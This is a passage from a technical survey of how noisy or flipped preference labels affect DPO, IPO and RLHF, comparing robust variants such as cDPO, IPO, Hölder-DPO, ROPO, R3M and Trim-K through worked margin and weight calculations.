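In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one of two answers. A single label then has a one-in-five chance of making the target infinite in the wrong direction. Collecting more labels per pair reduces the problem of infinite targets only slowly. Three raters would still be unanimous on this pair 52% of the time, and ten raters 11% of the time.

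An infinite target also stops the KL penalty from keeping the policy close to the reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. If this gap is infinite, the rejected answer has zero probability at any finite penalty strength $\beta$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible answers, A, B and C, which were equally likely under the reference model. The dataset contained one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced a policy that always answered A, whatever the beta. With IPO, the result depended on beta. At a beta of 1, the IPO loss for these comparisons is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. At a beta of 0.1, it is lowest at 96%, 3% and 0.1%.

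DPO also drives an answer's probability to zero if the answer never wins a comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data, since many answers appear only once and half of those lose.

One-sided labels also push the reward gaps in RLHF towards infinity, because developers fit the reward model to the same labels with the same loss as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting the labels fully, so the gaps stay finite and the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this regularisation.

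### What beta does

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that beta can slow the approach to the infinite target but cannot change the target. Its effect on speed can be very large. Suppose a policy chooses between only two answers, has one adjustable score for each, and is trained with a learning rate of 1. Each DPO step then raises the log-ratio between the answers by $2\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The table shows how long the log-ratio takes to rise by 22, which multiplies the odds between the answers by $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion.

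| Beta | Margin when the log-ratio has risen by 22 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | about 500 |
| 0.5 | 11 | about 120,000 |
| 1 | 22 | about 1.8 billion |

In practice, a high beta can therefore keep a policy close to the reference model, because training ends long before the policy moves far from it. But a higher learning rate or more passes through the data weaken this protection, because they let the policy move further before training stops.

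The first row also shows that a moderate margin can produce near-certainty between two answers. A margin of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% preference, but at a beta of 0.1, a policy that started with even odds becomes 3.6 billion times as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one. The policy can still spread its probability over many other answers.

### Where the probability goes

An infinite margin requires the rejected answer's probability to fall to zero, but it doesn't require the preferred answer to become likely. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a policy with a separate parameter for every answer and a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever every rejected answer has a probability of zero and every preferred answer has a probability above zero, however small. Suppose raters preferred "Canberra" to "Sydney" as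 the capital of Australia. A policy that gives "Sydney" a probability of zero and "Canberra" a probability of one in a trillion has the minimum loss on this label, even if it almost always answers "Melbourne".

Fisch and colleagues consider these assumptions fairly realistic, because language models have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels. However, the proof shows only that such policies minimise the loss, and training might still find a better policy.

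The analysis assumes a policy that chooses each word independently. Suppose raters prefer "the film was really great" to "the film was really dull". The four shared words cancel in the gradient, so training directly raises only the probability of "great" and directly lowers only that of "dull". At first, this makes the preferred sentence more likely. But once "great" makes up more than about a fifth of all words, which is its share of the preferred sentence, the other four words become too rare and the sentence's probability falls towards zero, until the policy writes "great great great great great".

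Fisch and colleagues show that the fall is faster when the two answers are similar, so stopping early enough to protect those pairs may leave the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more. A real language model chooses each word in context, so it can learn that "great" belongs at the end of the sentence. The example therefore shows how likelihood displacement can happen but is weak evidence of how severe it is in practice.

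### When flipped labels limit the margin

Random flips can stop the margin at a finite value when the right and wrong labels affect the same margin, but the target is still infinite for a margin whose labels all point the same way.

Suppose a dataset has ten comparisons between a polite refusal and a rude one, and one label is flipped. If the policy represents all ten pairs by the same features, they share one margin. The polite refusal wins 90% of the comparisons, so the target margin is 2.2. If the policy can tell the pairs apart, perhaps by an unusual word in each prompt, each pair has its own infinite target, and the flipped pair's target is in the wrong direction.

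A large network can learn the shared pattern and also memorise the exception. It may learn the pattern first, because most of the pairs push in the same direction. At a shared margin of 2.2, however, the flipped pair pushes towards an exception nine times as hard as each correct pair pushes the other way. The limit of 2.2 may therefore be temporary, because once the network has memorised the exception, the flipped label no longer holds back the other nine margins and they grow beyond it.

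rDPO removes the limit even if the pairs share a margin. If raters would always prefer the polite refusal, the clean-label loss that rDPO restores has an infinite target. Correcting the bias from random flips therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence, and can make it worse.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a soft one that has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. As Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write it, the loss is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for the recorded label and the opposite one:

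$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The plus sign between the two losses is the important difference from rDPO, which has a minus sign there. The last expression follows because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$. cDPO is thus the DPO loss plus $\varepsilon m$, a penalty proportional to the margin. The weight becomes $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With an epsilon of 0.1, the margin stops growing at 2.2, even on a pair that the model has memorised.

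Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, arrive at almost the same loss by a different route. They assume that an adversary can move a share $\rho$ (rho) of each label's probability to the opposite answer, and they minimise the loss in the worst case:

$$\ell_{\text{TPO}}(m) = \ell(m) + \rho\,\max(0, m)$$

The target margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for $\rho$ between 0 and ½, and infinite if $\rho$ is zero. Jian and Yang's loss differs from cDPO only at negative margins, where it does not subtract a penalty from a pair's weight. At a margin of −4, a pair has a weight of 0.98 under this loss and 0.88 under cDPO with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The loss therefore corrects the policy's mistakes slightly faster, but it also gives wrong labels slightly more influence.

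Both losses apply the same limit to every hard label, including those that are certainly right, so preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney" as Australia's capital gets the same target as preferring a slightly better poem about rain. Smoothing with an epsilon of 0.1 has the same average effect as flipping another 10% of the labels at random, but adds no random variation. Smoothing therefore shrinks strong preferences the most and can misrank answers that raters compared only indirectly. If 10% of the labels are already wrong and similar pairs share a margin, smoothing lowers the limit further, from 2.2 to 1.5.

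Smoothing limits the margin but doesn't directly limit the policy's probabilities. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 2.2 still multiplies the odds by 3.6 billion, while at a beta of 1 it multiplies them by only 9. Developers therefore need to combine smoothing with a higher beta to keep the policy moderate.

Jian and Yang's full method also protects against changes in the prompts and in the mix of data. Their tests show a mixed effect on general abilities. When they raised rho from 0 to 0.05 in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, its score rose from 50.8 to 53.1 on an instruction-following test but fell from 9.4 to 8.2 on hard mathematics problems.

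### IPO's finite target

IPO gives every hard label a target margin of ½. Reaching that margin multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 150 when beta is 0.1, and by 1.6 when beta is 1. Beta therefore determines both the final odds and how quickly training reaches them.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive IPO by replacing log-odds with probabilities in the training objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain from any preference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model still matters.

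Fisch and colleagues object that IPO can respond wrongly to consistent evidence. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. IPO gives each comparison a target margin of ½, which puts A ahead of C by 1. If a rater then confirms that A beats C, the gap shrinks to 0.67, because the new comparison also has a target margin of ½. One would expect the extra evidence to widen the gap.

By IPO's standard, however, 0.67 is the correct gap. IPO scores an answer by how often it would beat a randomly chosen answer, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win. A scores five sixths and C one sixth, a difference of two thirds. The gap of 1 was too large because the dataset lacked a direct comparison between A and C. The objection still shows a weakness in IPO, because its margins depend on which pairs are in the dataset, even when all the labels agree.

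### Soft labels

A fixed limit is the same for every preference. If several raters label each pair, or an AI judge gives a probability instead of choosing one response, developers can use a separate soft label $p$ for each pair. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $1-p$ in the cDPO loss makes the target margin equal to the log-odds of $p$. This margin is correct if the soft label is accurate.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, geometric DPO or GDPO, which multiplies the margin by $2p-1$:

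$$\ell_{\text{GDPO}}(m) = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

The multiplier is 0.9 for a 95% preference, 0.1 for a 55% preference and zero for a tie. Weak preferences therefore have little effect on the policy at first. But the target margin is still infinite for any preference above 50%, so GDPO slows the margin's growth without stopping it. If a pair is tied, cDPO pushes its margin back to zero, while GDPO has no effect on it.

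Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, which penalises confidence when the preference is weak. They treat the soft label as uncertain and minimise the loss for the least favourable probability within a certain distance of it. When neither probability limit is reached, this adds a penalty to the soft-label loss:

$$\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}\;|m|$$

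Here, $\rho$ sets how far the true probability may be from the soft label. The square root is largest for ties and zero for unanimous preferences. The table compares the target margins of these methods.

| Share preferring the answer | Soft-label cDPO | Hard labels, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | IPO | GDPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.1 | unlimited | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.3 | unlimited | 0.72 |
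| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.49 | unlimited | 3.14 |
| 100%, or one hard label | unlimited | 2.20 | 0.5 | unlimited | unlimited |

With these settings, DPO-PRO gives every preference below about 65% a target of zero, so it discards real but weak preferences. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty vanishes on a single hard label, which makes DPO-PRO identical to DPO, so it offers no protection in the most common kind of dataset unless developers smooth the labels first.

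Kim and colleagues' tests also suggest that DPO-PRO does worse than DPO when labels are clean. They trained models to write reward functions for a public health programme that allocates phone calls to mothers. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO fell to 45.0%, while DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Robustness to noise could explain a smaller fall than DPO's, but not such a large rise, so the test may be unreliable.

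More accurate margins do not always produce better answers. The GDPO experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, to supply soft labels for pairs of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. cDPO predicted preferences best on average across three sets of test pairs, but its plans won 36% of comparisons against GPT-4's, while DPO's won 66% and GDPO's 72%. The paper attributes this mismatch to choosing the most probable text at every step. If the reference model gives a mediocre answer a higher probability than a better one, an accurate margin may not be enough to make the better answer more probable.

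For example, suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give a mediocre answer as a good one, and 80% of raters prefer the good one. At a beta of 1, the correct margin of 1.39 multiplies the good answer's odds by 4, so the mediocre answer is still five times as likely. An overconfident margin of 6 would make the good answer 20 times as likely as the mediocre one. Overconfidence can therefore improve the policy's most probable answer, but lowering beta would also do this without overstating the raters' preference. The comparison may also favour methods that exploit the judge's preferences, because PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and judged the results.

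### Learning from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model but keep DPO's simple training. They first fit a reward model to the preference labels and then train the policy so that its margin matches the difference between the two rewards, $\Delta r$:

$$\ell_{\text{distil}}(m) = (\Delta r - m)^2$$

This is called distillation. A reward model gives every answer a finite score, so every target margin is finite. The policy also learns the strength of each preference, which a hard label omits. However, the reward model learns from the same labels, and its own loss also pushes the gap between scores towards infinity. Its scores stay moderate only if developers regularise it or stop its training early. If it gives an 80% preference a reward gap of 6, which is far too large, the policy learns the same overconfidence.

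To test the method on biased data, Fisch and colleagues used a reward model trained on human judgements as a stand-in for true preferences between summaries. They selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of comparisons. When it won at most half of them, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases generally worked best. For each batch, the policy learned from whichever reward model it already matched best, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model.

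Fisch and colleagues had to know about the length bias to build this group of reward models. Using reward models saved at different points in training instead brought no improvement. On a dataset of helpful answers without an added bias, the group helped only slightly. Its policy beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO.

They also tried adding the penalty directly to DPO. This penalises the policy for giving too little probability to answers the reference model would produce, which makes the target margin finite in their simplified analysis. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of penalty does not reliably prevent a policy from exploiting errors in its learned rewards. The earlier guarantees for it assume that mixing two permitted policies always gives another permitted policy, which is not true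 of language models.

Huang and colleagues argue that the usual penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. They replace the log-ratio in DPO's margin with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the rejected answer keeps its original probability and beta is 0.1. To reach a margin of 2.2, DPO must make the preferred answer 3.6 billion times as likely as before, but the new formula requires only a factor of 20. The new formula does much less to keep rejected answers from becoming very unlikely. The logarithm dominates when $z$ is close to zero, so a very small probability for the rejected answer can still produce a large margin.

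### Lost minority preferences without noise

Even a perfect reward model can lead to a policy that almost never gives the answer a minority prefers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, using the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. The argument also applies to DPO if it learns the same rewards, because it then has the same optimal policy.

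Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer "tea" to "coffee", so the correct reward gap is 0.41. The table shows how often the trained policy would choose tea over coffee.

| Reference model's share for tea | Trained policy, beta = 1 | Trained policy, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy matches people's preferences only if beta is 1 and the reference model is neutral. It inherits any bias in the reference model, and a low beta greatly exaggerates the majority's preference. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer zero probability, and no finite reward can bring that answer back.

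They report that this extreme is common in practice. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave almost all of their combined probability to one of them. But this partly reflects length, since each additional word makes a text less probable. A model may give one long recommendation of coffee a tiny probability and still often recommend coffee in different words, so comparing two texts doesn't show that a point of view has disappeared.

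Whether a policy should match the split in people's preferences also depends on the question. If 40% of raters prefer coffee, suggesting it 40% of the time seems reasonable. But if 80% of raters choose the correct answer to a sum, the policy shouldn't give a wrong answer 20% of the time.

For cases where matching is desirable, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with a reward for variety, $-\log\pi(y \mid x)$. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which reproduces the preference shares exactly. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced mostly meaningless text, because there are far more meaningless answers than sensible ones and each keeps a little probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the original penalty for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. This version reduced the mismatch between the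 policy's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match.

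## Theory: how much one corrupted comparison can do

Gradient drift and overconfidence come from the combined effect of many labels. A single corrupted comparison might also distort the policy by itself, as one extreme measurement can distort an average. This depends on how large that pair's gradient can get compared with the sum of all the others.

### Where a heavy tail can lie

Noise is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are fairly common. A preference label has only two values, so its errors can't be extreme, and any heavy tail must come from something other than the label.

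One possibility is the rater's error in judging quality. Suppose a rater perceives the true reward gap plus a random error and records only which answer seems better. Logistic errors then give the Bradley–Terry model, and Cauchy errors give the heavy-tailed model. If the true gap is 5, the worse answer wins 0.7% of the time with logistic errors and 6.3% of the time with Cauchy errors of the same scale. But the rater records the same wrong label whether they underestimate the gap by 6 or by 600, so heavy-tailed errors produce more wrong labels on clear-cut pairs, not more extreme labels. If many raters compare the same pair, Cauchy errors shrink DPO's target margin much as random flips do, to 2.7 for a true gap of 5 and 3.4 for a true gap of 10.

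The tail can also be in the sizes of the pairs' gradients. The size of a pair's gradient is beta times the pair's weight times the length of $d$, the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients. In DPO the weight never exceeds 1, so only $d$ can make one pair's gradient extreme, but in IPO the weight is unbounded.

The length of $d$ may grow with the length of the answers, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and so is its gradient. An answer 100 times as long has a gradient about 10 times as large if the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, and 100 times as large if they all point the same way. The theory mostly omits this effect. Yang and colleagues assume that each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*,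 assume that the length of the log-probability's gradient has a fixed upper limit.

### One flipped pair in a batch and in a dataset

Training usually updates the policy after each small batch of pairs. Suppose a batch has 16 pairs, the policy favours the better answer in each by a margin of 4, one label is flipped, and $d$ has the same size and direction for every pair. The 15 correct labels have a combined weight of $15 \times 0.018 = 0.27$, and the flipped one has a weight of 0.98. The flipped pair outweighs the rest of the batch by about 3.6 to 1, so the update lowers the margin. If the 15 correct pairs concern unrelated subjects, so that their gradients are at right angles, their combined effect is only 0.07 and the ratio is 14 to 1. Gradient clipping, which shortens any update above a set length, can make this step smaller but doesn't change its direction.

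Over a whole dataset, the flipped pair matters much less. With 10,000 pairs at a margin of 4, the correct labels have a combined weight of 180, so the flipped pair's push is about 0.5% as large. The batch that contains it has a net push of 0.71 in the wrong direction, but every other batch pushes 0.29 in the right direction, so the next three batches more than reverse it. Cancelling the correct labels over a full pass would take either one flipped pair with a $d$ about 180 times as long as the others, or about 180 ordinary flips, which is 1.8% of the dataset.

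One ordinary flipped label can therefore dominate a training step but not a whole training run. These figures assume that all pairs share a margin. If the flipped pair has features that the other pairs lack, training on those pairs does not correct the error, but the error also has little effect on them.

### Influence functions

An influence function measures how sensitive the end result of training is to a small amount of contamination. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the data consists of corrupted pairs, and let $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the loss. The influence function is the rate at which these parameters change when contamination begins:

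$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the corrupted pairs, and $H$ is the average curvature, or second derivative, of the loss on the clean data. Fujisawa and colleagues derive the formula from the fact that the total gradient is zero at the minimum, by differentiating that condition. The corrupted pairs push the parameters with a force given by $g$, and $H$ determines how strongly the clean pairs push back once the parameters move.

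When all comparisons share a single margin and the true preference is 98.2%, DPO's best margin is 4. A contrary label has a weight of 0.982, and the curvature is $\sigma(4)\,\sigma(-4) = 0.0177$, so the label's influence is $-0.982/0.0177$, or about −56. Replacing one label in 10,000 with a contrary one lowers the margin by 0.0056. The influence is large because the loss is almost flat at a margin of 4. IPO's loss has a constant curvature of 2, and a contrary label's influence in the same example is only about −1, so the same replacement lowers IPO's margin by 0.0001.

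The influence function is a linear approximation, so it works only for small amounts of contamination. If 10% of the labels in this example were contrary, it would predict a margin of −1.6, but the exact margin is 2.0. It also requires the loss to have a minimum at finite parameters. If raters unanimously prefer one answer, the DPO loss has no such minimum, so the influence function does not exist.

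Statisticians classify losses by how an outlier's influence changes as the outlier becomes more extreme. Here, the outlier is a flipped label, which becomes more extreme as its margin falls towards minus infinity. Its influence is unbounded if it grows without limit, bounded if it stays below a ceiling, and redescending if it eventually returns to zero.

Fujisawa and colleagues argue that the usual losses are not redescending. Their analysis puts an upper limit on $d$, so only the weight can grow. As the contradiction gets stronger, DPO's weight approaches 1, cDPO's approaches $1-\varepsilon$, rDPO's approaches $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and IPO's goes to infinity. Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed flip rate; at 10%, the cDPO and rDPO limits are 0.9 and 1.125. The written proof for DPO shows only that the influence stays below a ceiling, but because the weight approaches 1, the influence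 cannot return to zero unless $d$ itself vanishes.

The classification describes extreme cases and does not rank the losses in ordinary ones. IPO is the only unbounded loss here, but it is much less sensitive than DPO in the example above. Being unbounded matters only if something else in training pushes a correct margin far above ½.

### Hölder-DPO

DPO's sensitivity to contradicted labels comes from the logarithm in its loss. As the model's probability for the recorded label, $\sigma(m)$, approaches zero, $-\log\sigma(m)$ grows without limit. Making a very improbable label slightly less improbable therefore always reduces the loss. Fujisawa and colleagues' method, Hölder-DPO, uses the power $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ instead of the logarithm, where $\gamma$ (gamma) is a positive setting. This power stays between 0 and 1. Its derivative contains DPO's weight and an extra factor:

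$$\sigma(m)^\gamma\,\sigma(-m)$$

The extra factor is close to 1 for labels to which the model assigns high probability and close to 0 for labels to which it assigns very low probability. At the default gamma of 2, a flipped label at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.0003, while a correct label at a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.017. The weight goes to zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly, so the influence is redescending.

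The loss used in training differs from the theoretical one. In theory, a second term averages over all possible data and stops the model from exaggerating preferences. Fujisawa and colleagues replace that average with one over the training pairs, which gives each pair the loss

$$\ell(m) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^\gamma + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}$$

They acknowledge that this approximation is coarse, and it changes the method considerably. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^\gamma\,\sigma(-m)^2$. With $\gamma = 2$, the weight is about 0.0019 at margins of both 4 and −4, so a flipped pair at −4 counts as much as a correct pair at 4, instead of far less. The weight still approaches zero as the margin becomes very negative.

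At this gamma, $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ also equals −1 at every margin. The default Hölder-DPO is therefore a symmetric loss, like those that Nishimori and colleagues propose. It shares their resistance to random flips, so any good results with random flips may come from symmetry rather than from the redescending property. It also shares their infinite target margins, so it does not prevent overconfidence.

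A redescending loss also does little to reduce the influence of labels that only mildly contradict the model. A comparison with a margin of −1 still has 62% of the maximum weight in training. To show that the loss ignores flips altogether, Fujisawa and colleagues assume what they call tail contamination. Under this assumption, a model trained on clean data would give almost every flipped label a probability so low that the average of $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ over flipped labels is close to zero. Unlike the influence function, this argument does not require contamination to be rare.

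The tail contamination assumption is plausible if someone prefers "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, since a clean model might give that label a probability of 1%, whose square is 0.0001. But if 55% of raters prefer one poem to another, a flipped label has a probability of 45%, whose square is about 0.2. The assumption therefore fails for close pairs, where raters also tend to make the most errors.

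If the assumption holds, the trained model can also estimate the share of correct labels:

$$\overline{\sigma}\times\frac{\overline{\sigma^{\gamma}}}{\overline{\sigma^{1+\gamma}}}$$

The bars denote averages over the training pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues added the first factor because the fraction alone is never below 1. If the model assigns probability 1 to correct labels and 0 to flipped labels, the formula gives the exact share of correct labels.

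However, the formula also counts honest disagreement between raters as contamination. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first answer in every pair, nobody makes an error and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. With a gamma of 2, the estimated share of wrong labels is 14%. If the model becomes certain of the majority's choice, as the training loss encourages, the estimate rises to 20%. Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate of about 25% for Anthropic's HH dataset may therefore include many labels from honest raters in the minority.

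### Dr. DPO and ROPO

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reweights the pairs through a loss on the whole dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

The setting $\beta'$ (beta prime) is separate from DPO's beta. Differentiating the loss gives each pair the weight

$$\frac{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]}\;\sigma(-m)$$

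The fraction is below 1 if the model assigns the label a lower probability than it assigns a typical label. At a beta prime of 2, which Wu and colleagues describe as risk-tolerant, a flipped pair at a margin of −4 gets 7.4 times the weight of a correct pair at a margin of 4. At a beta prime of 1, the two pairs get the same weight. At 0.5, a more conservative setting, the flipped pair gets 1/55 of the correct pair's weight.

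Dr. DPO is redescending at any finite $\beta'$. In the formula above, when one label becomes extremely unlikely, the numerator goes to zero while the average in the denominator hardly changes. Apart from the denominator, Dr. DPO's weight is identical to Hölder-DPO's theoretical weight with $\gamma = 1/\beta'$. The formula contradicts Fujisawa and colleagues, who list Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending and give its influence the same kind of non-zero limit as DPO's.

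Dr. DPO's loss corresponds to reweighting the data to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for departing from equal weights. This is the opposite of optimising against the worst case, which is how Wu and colleagues describe the method. A worst-case method would give more weight to the pairs that the policy fits badly, including flipped ones.

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss:

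$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The added term $\sigma(-m)$ is a symmetric loss that is almost flat for strongly contradicted labels, so the weight is highest for pairs with a margin near 0 and falls towards $4\alpha/(1+\alpha)^2$ as the contradiction grows. This limit is about ½, ¼ and ⅛ for the $\alpha$ values of 6, 14 and 30 that Liang and colleagues tested. ROPO's influence is therefore bounded, but it is not redescending because the weight does not fall to 0.

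After each round of training, ROPO also filters the data by removing the pairs with the largest losses. Liang and colleagues recommend removing 20%. They keep the logarithmic term partly because the added term alone would turn every majority preference into certainty, which they worry could lead to discrimination against minorities.

### Winsorizing, outlier terms and reliability weights

Winsorizing means replacing the most extreme values in a sample with less extreme ones. *CompassDPO* (2026) applies a soft version to the pairs with the highest DPO losses, which reduces their share of the update but preserves part of the gradient from hard examples. A fixed cap on the loss would remove that gradient, because a constant loss has a slope of zero. CompassDPO also weakens updates that conflict with the preference direction the policy is learning, but only after a warm-up period and only for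 a limited number of pairs.

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2024, models corrupted labels as sparse outliers. As Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) explain in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, it gives every pair an adjustable shift $\delta$ and a penalty proportional to the size of that shift. In DPO, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta) + \lambda\,|\delta|$$

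The best shift is zero as long as DPO's weight is below $\lambda$ (lambda). Above that, the shift grows until the weight equals lambda. R3M therefore caps the weight at lambda, which makes its influence bounded but not redescending. With a lambda of 0.2, for example, no label can have a weight above 0.2, but even an absurd label keeps a weight of 0.2. Luo and colleagues object that the penalty biases the result. They also note that R3M's theory requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. Going from 100 wrong labels among 10,000 to 1,000 among a million would fit this requirement, but a constant 10% would not.

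The table uses the same batch of 16 with one flipped label. A ratio above 1 means the flipped pair outweighs the 15 correct ones. Dr. DPO's weights omit the denominator, but this does not affect the ratio.

| Loss | Correct label, margin 4 | Flipped label, margin −4 | Ratio of flipped pair to the other 15 | Weight of an extreme outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.98 | 3.6 | 1 |
| R3M, λ = 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
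| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.143 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 1.125 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.066 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.07 | 0 |

rDPO gets a ratio below 1 even though it gives the flipped label more weight than DPO does, because it also gives correct labels eight times as much. A loss can therefore protect a batch without reducing the weight of outliers.

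Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, can reverse a label as well as discount it. It gives each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. The method first trains the policy with ordinary DPO. It then divides the margins by a measure of their spread, lowers the reliability of pairs whose scaled margin is below a negative cutoff, and trains the policy again with the new reliabilities.

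A penalty on $-\log w$ keeps the reliability of all other pairs at exactly 1. Once the reliability falls below a chosen saturation level, the penalty stops growing and the next update sets the reliability to 0. For example, suppose the cutoff is −1 and the saturation level is 0.5. If a pair's scaled margin stays at −4, its reliability falls from 1 to 0.64, then to 0.39, and then to 0. From then on, training favours the answer that the rater rejected. If the rater's label was correct, this does more harm than a redescending loss, which at worst ignores the label.

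### Trim-K

Yang and colleagues' Trim-K method limits the size of $d$ instead of the weight. It gives each pair a score $s$, the size of the gradient shift that flipping the pair's label would cause, and removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the maximum number of labels an attacker could flip.

Removing pairs also changes the average gradient when every label is correct, and Yang and colleagues call this change the clean defence bias. The flips among the remaining pairs cause a further shift. For a log-linear policy trained on $N$ pairs, the total error in the average gradient is at most

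$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{defence bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving damage}}$$

Here, $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(K)}$ are the scores of the removed pairs, and $\delta$ now stands for the highest score that remains.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have a score of 0.2 and the rest have a score of 0.02, and an attacker can flip 100 labels. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.002. If Trim-K removes the 100 high-scoring pairs, the attacker can shift it by at most 0.0002. But the bound on the defence bias is 0.0022, so the guarantee is weaker than the bound without a defence. This is true for any set of scores, because the worst possible shift for ordinary DPO is the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee cannot be used to rank the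 methods.

The bound assumes that each removed pair had a weight of 1, so the actual defence bias can be much smaller. With the actual weights of correct labels, the total error in the example is at most 0.0013 at the start of training and 0.00024 at a margin of 4, compared with 0.002 for undefended DPO. Trimming therefore helps most when the removed pairs would have contributed little to training because the policy had already learned the same preferences from other pairs.

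A guarantee for the gradient also constrains the final parameters only weakly if the loss is nearly flat. Yang and colleagues bound the change in the parameters by dividing the gradient error by a minimum curvature, which they note can be very small. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters increases the curvature but introduces another bias. Their alternative, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all pairs and smoothly reduces the weight of those with high scores, so it loses less of the clean data.

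### Correct but surprising labels

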